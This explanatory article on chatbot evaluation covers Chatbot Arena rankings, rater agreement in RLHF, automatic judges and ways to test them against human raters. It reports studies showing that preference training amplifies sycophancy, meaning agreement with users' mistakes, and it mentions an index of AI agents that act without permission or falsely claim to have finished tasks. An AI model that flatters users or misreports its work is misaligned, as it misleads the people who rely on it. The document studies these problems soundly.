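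But choosing between versions that really differ can produce a gain that lasts as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Noise may explain part of that gap, but any real difference would remain. A company that tries 27 versions therefore has an advantage over one that tries a single version, and the winning version may suit Arena's visitors best without being better at anything else.

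Meta's Llama 4 shows how this can mislead people. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added a separate entry for the version that Meta had released for download. The votes for the first entry were real, but they didn't apply to that version.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and argued that developers could use it to train for the ranking. When they trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an automatic judge and 500 fixed questions, so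 the experiment doesn't show that human votes would change as much. This objection is fair, but it doesn't address the concern about unequal access to the data.

Arena also complained that the critics had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of "open". The paper lists 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the trained weights, which together make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

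On fairness, Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had left this unclear. Good evidence supports both the critics' claim that companies used private testing very unequally and Arena's claim that luck alone gives only a modest and temporary gain.

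### What Arena has changed

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals and now keeps a public list of retired models. The critics had found that Arena had stopped, or almost stopped, showing voters 205 of 243 public models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort scores, because a retired model keeps a score based on older prompts while visitors' requests change. In the critics' simulation with four invented models, retiring one partway through changed the ranking of all four.

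Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This label addresses scores that are high by chance. For models that join the ranking shortly before their release, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in October 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

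Arena hasn't accepted the critics' main demand, that it publish every score, including those of versions a company abandons. Under the October policy, developers still get private test results confidentially, may withdraw a model during testing and may try several versions. The policy sets no fixed limit on how many, whereas Singh and colleagues had suggested a maximum of about three at a time. Readers still can't tell whether a high score comes from a company's only attempt or the best of thirty.

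In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through, which introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them the same way it does for style.

### What a score supports

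If chatbot A is 20 points ahead of chatbot B and the margin of error is narrow enough, the bank can conclude that Arena's visitors would choose A in about 53 of every 100 votes on the kinds of prompts they bring to the site. This average preference doesn't measure accuracy and, like other relative judgments, doesn't show whether either chatbot is good enough to use.

The visitors do not represent the public, let alone the bank's customers. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Their prompts reflect this. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations that Singh and colleagues mention, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none were about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

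The mixture matters because the gap between two systems can vary widely with the topic. Chiang and colleagues used an automatic judge to compare GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games and 53% on recommending films. On Arena's scale, those are leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. The 600-point figure is very rough because it rests on so few prompts, but an overall score would hide even a much smaller difference between topics.

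Arena has responded by publishing separate rankings for particular subjects and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. It has also begun to measure things that voters may not notice. In October 2026 it introduced an index of how often AI agents act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

The bank can reasonably use the most relevant of these rankings to narrow dozens of chatbots down to a few. But a 20-point lead shouldn't decide between the last two, because its customers ask about mortgages and often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

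## What happens when these judgments train models or test automatic judges?

Suppose the bank decides to improve its own chatbot instead of buying one, and asks people which of two answers they prefer. It can train the chatbot as OpenAI trained its summariser, by the method that OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* outlines, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models usually rely on the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena's ranking, but apply it to single answers instead of whole systems:

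log-odds that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = score of answer 1 − score of answer 2

### How often the raters agree

The early papers reported modest agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported that the raters OpenAI hired agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, roughly three times in four. Two papers from 2022 applied the method to general assistants. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between crowd workers and the company's researchers.

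Newer figures are similar. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and 0.35 for those on the arts. These tasks differ too much to show a trend, since a long report is harder to judge than a short summary.

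Some of this disagreement comes from raters who change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some pairs again after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference. That makes the test more dependable, but it leaves out the close comparisons that often determine which of two good chatbots is judged better.

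### Random errors and shared ones

Random disagreement mostly means that more votes are needed. Suppose the bank's raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, and then a fifth of them start choosing at random. The better answer's share of the votes falls from 80% to 74%. That is still a majority, so a reward model with enough votes can still learn which answers are better, but the bank needs nearly twice as many votes to be equally sure.

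A bias that raters share is more harmful. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that early repayment is always free, and raters prefer an answer that goes along with this mistake to one that corrects it 55% of the time. More votes only make the reward model more certain that agreeing is better. Training then enlarges the effect. If all the agreeing answers get one score and all the correcting answers another, the standard formula gives:

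new odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^β

Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the chatbot agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.25. With β at 10, the raters' five-point lean multiplies those odds by about 7.4, to 1.86. The chatbot then agrees 65% of the time, more than three times as often as before.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users when they are wrong. Training that changes the model only slightly makes sycophancy more common if agreeing answers get higher scores on average than correcting ones. For a reward model trained on unlimited data, whether they do depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer.

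Training can therefore make agreement rarer even when raters favour it in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake would cost the customer thousands. The average log-odds is negative, so gentle training would make agreement rarer. The proof also implies that training changes little when the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there are few answers of the other kind to promote.

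*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so quality control based on agreement doesn't remove it. It could even increase the bias if the bank dismissed the few raters who kept choosing the correction.

### Have models learned to flatter?

Human preferences seem to reward agreement, though less than people often assume. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that both people and models trained to predict preferences sometimes chose a convincing answer that flattered the user over a correct one. They also found that, in the preferences Anthropic had collected for its early assistants, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

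In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta's researchers used a language model to grade how far each answer in the same collection and two others endorsed the user's view. The grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test examples. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

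| Collection | Gap for all claims | Gap for mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

These results are compatible with Sharma's, because people's choices are hard to predict and a feature can be one of the best predictors while making only a modest difference. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for mistaken claims on Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they share the mistake in the prompt. They did not test this, and the three collections differ in too many other ways to show whether it is true. The bank could test it by having both the customers who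 asked the questions and other customers compare the same answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that accepted the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers also optimised for these rewards by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, the share of kept answers that endorsed the mistake rose on those 30% to 40% of questions and fell on the rest. The experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the raters, since a reward model can also learn their preferences badly.

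The evidence that training makes models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues, who found that crowd workers overlooked errors in confident answers, also found that Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Meta had trained Llama on a large number of human preferences, but Llama differed from the other models in many ways, and the study did not compare one model before and after preference training. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. Two of the three also worked for Cohere, whose Command 52B seemed the least assertive for its quality.

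### How well could a perfect judge do?

Researchers usually test reward models and other automatic judges by checking how often they match people, so the people's own errors limit the result.

Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer 85% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A judge that always picks the better answer would match a single rater only 85% of the time, the majority of three raters 94% of the time, and the majority of five 97% of the time.

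This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, everyone might agree on 49% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters would again agree 74.5% of the time, but no judge could expect to match a single rater more often than that. A judge's highest possible expected agreement with a single rater therefore lies somewhere between 74.5% and 85%, and the agreement rate between raters isn't enough to determine where.

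The study of research reports overlooks this range when it treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for models and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. 71.4% is the lowest that limit could be. If the pairs were about equally hard, a perfect judge would match one expert 83% of the time, and the model would be much further from the limit.

Beyond chance, a judge can beat the ceiling only by sharing the raters' errors. In *TaP*, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, which puts the ceiling at about 89% at most, but a language model matched one of them on 90% of pairs. With 300 pairs, the excess could easily be chance, and that person may have been more careful than the others. But the model could also have shared the rater's leanings, so a very high match is not always a good sign.

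For numerical scores, the corresponding rule is the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of judge's scores)

This formula gives the limit of √0.5, or 0.71, for human scores with a reliability of 0.5. Averaging five such raters raises the reliability to 0.83 and the limit to 0.91. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a judge's correlation with the true scores. If a perfectly repeatable judge has a correlation of 0.50 with single ratings of reliability 0.5, the estimate is 0.50 / √0.5, or 0.71.

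Like the Spearman-Brown formula, this formula counts errors that all the raters share as part of the true score, so a judge with the same bias gets a high correlation. Both calculations also assume that each item has one right verdict, which is false for items with rating indeterminacy.

### When judges agree with each other

When human verdicts are very unreliable, it is hard to tell whether an automatic judge is any good. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had seven raters sort 90 astronomy questions by whether later papers had answered them, partly addressed them, raised them again or ignored them. Five of the raters were language models. The other two were human, a non-expert and a professional team that Mao counts as one rater.

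| Raters compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The non-expert and the professional team | 0.17 |
| Each model and the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Each model and the non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

A researcher who compared the two newest models only with each other would have reported about three times the agreement found between people. Mao concludes that the categories were too loosely defined for anyone to apply reliably. This seems right, although agreement between two human raters is weak evidence of how well people in general would agree.

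The low figures don't prove that the models were wrong. If kappa behaved like a correlation and one person's reliability were 0.17, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.41 with that person. Two other checks are more informative because they don't depend on human verdicts. When Mao gave the original judge, GPT-4.1, papers from a different question, in 20% of cases it still reported that they had taken the question up, compared with 74% for the correct papers. The judge also relied partly on the names of the categories. When Mao replaced the names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, the judge's new verdicts matched its old ones with a kappa of only 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when Mao reran it unchanged.

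A judge's self-consistency is even weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92%. But both models' scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, and Llama, the more consistent model, had the lower correlation (0.28, compared with 0.34 for Qwen). Llama also scored answers 23 points too high on average.

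Human error can't explain these low correlations, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. Most studies of generated text find far lower agreement, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The answers came from a very small version of GPT-2, so many may have been obviously good or bad, but it's also worth checking that the raters worked separately. The two judges are old and small, so we can't infer the accuracy of current judges from theirs.

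### A steadier instrument, or a copy of human bias?

Supporters of automatic judges argue that steadiness is valuable because single human verdicts are so noisy. It is also what makes judges attractive for settling contradictory reproductions. Amin and colleagues give the argument a precise form, in which the average squared error of a group's estimate has three parts:

error = bias² + random error that members share + independent error / number of members

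Adding people to a panel reduces only their independent error. One person's verdict contains a lot of this error, so a model with a small bias can be closer to the average opinion than that person is. With many people, the independent errors mostly average out, and the model's bias matters more. This explains why, in a study of toxic comments, one model's estimate was as good as three to five women's verdicts but not as good as fifty. Running the same model repeatedly helped little because it had little independent error to remove.

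Critics reply that automatic judges copy human biases and add errors of their own. Using several judges helps only if their errors differ, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that they mostly don't. The study tested 32 models on three sets of 1,000 language puzzles, such as whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. Error was the squared difference between the spread of the models' labels and the spread of the people's. On one task, the label of a single randomly chosen person had an expected error of 0.454. This error is inversely proportional to the number of people, so two people would get 0.227. The 32 models together got 0.197, which makes them equivalent to 2.3 people.

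On the other two tasks, the panel was worth 3.8 and 3.4 people. The researchers estimate that adding any number of similar judges would raise the three figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 people when labelling toxic comments. The most accurate models did not form the best panel, because strong models tended to make the same errors. Replacing one or two of them with weaker models made the panel more accurate and more varied.

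These results seem to contradict Amin's, in which a single model was worth more than 1.5 people on toxicity. The difference may arise because Li's judges each gave their own verdict, whereas Amin's model estimated what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. If 60% of people would choose one label and all 32 judges choose it, the panel has picked the most popular answer but greatly overstated its support. This explanation is untested, since the two studies used different comments and models. If it is right, a bank that wants to know what percentage of its customers an answer would offend would do better to ask the judge for that percentage than for its own verdict.

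Automatic judges can also pass on faults from their instructions. In the Meta study, researchers trained a small model with rewards from a judge, using scoring guides that either emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness or played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the guides that emphasised these values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played them down. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. Replacing human raters with a judge therefore doesn't automatically remove flattery from training.

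### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Since judges do well on some tasks and badly on others, the bank needs to test one on its own task. The AltRA-Test, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) introduce in *ALTRA-TEST*, checks whether a group of raters agrees about as well when a judge takes the place of one member. The raters don't all have to see the same items. The test works as follows:

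1. Collect at least three human labels for each item, and one label from the judge. About 100 items are often enough.
2. Draw a random sample of the same number of items, allowing repeats.
3. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random. Make a second set by replacing one of the three with the judge's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human sets and for the mixed sets.
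5. Allow a small loss of agreement, by default 10% of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so the mixed sets need an alpha above 0.56.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed sets meet the requirement in at least 95% of the rounds.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. The share rose to 47% when each judge used whichever prompt worked best, but that overstates their performance, because the best of up to five attempts on the same data partly reflects luck. On ratings of news summaries, the alpha among human raters was 0.60. Including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, while including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65.

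One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known answers to check the test against. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when raters are mostly right.

The test works less well when people barely agree, because its allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level. A judge can also pass overall but fail for part of the population. On the DICES safety conversations, four models passed with all raters together, but three of them failed among Latino raters.

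A deeper limit, which Omar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with human raters. If both rate confident answers highly, even when they're false, the judge will agree with the raters. A judge that caught the false statements would disagree with them and might fail the test.

### A few human ratings and many automatic ones

The bank doesn't have to choose between people and judges. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a judge rate every answer and people rate a random sample, which then serves to correct the judge's average:

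estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge gives 2,000 answers an average score of 4.3, and the bank's advisers score a random sample of them 0.4 lower on average than the judge. The corrected average is then 3.9. The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, but the result is more precise when the judge predicts human scores well.

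Kim's formula calculates the number of human ratings needed from R², the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores can predict. If the bank wants the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 automatic ones are enough. More automatic ratings would reduce the number of human ratings by at most five, because the minimum is 200 × (1 − R²), or 60. With a judge like Tiwari's Qwen, whose correlation of 0.34 means an R² of about 0.12, the bank would need at least 176 human ratings.

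Unreliable raters raise this minimum too. The attenuation formula caps R² at the reliability of the human scores. If that reliability is 0.5, even a perfect automatic judge can't reduce the required human ratings below 100.

The bank can reduce the number of human ratings a little further by having people rate more of the answers where the judge is weakest. Suppose R² is 0.8 for 500 questions about opening hours and fees, and 0.3 for 500 about debt. The plan that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 answers of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Sampling both kinds equally would take about 101.

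All of this treats the human scores as the truth, and Kim states that the method does not deal with unreliable or inconsistent raters. If the judge correctly finds errors in 25% of the answers and the advisers notice errors in only 5%, the correction will pull the estimate down to about 5%. Kim's calculation also covers only one human rating per answer. If one harsh adviser scores the whole sample, that adviser's severity will bias the estimate for all 2,000 answers, so the bank should divide the sample among several advisers.
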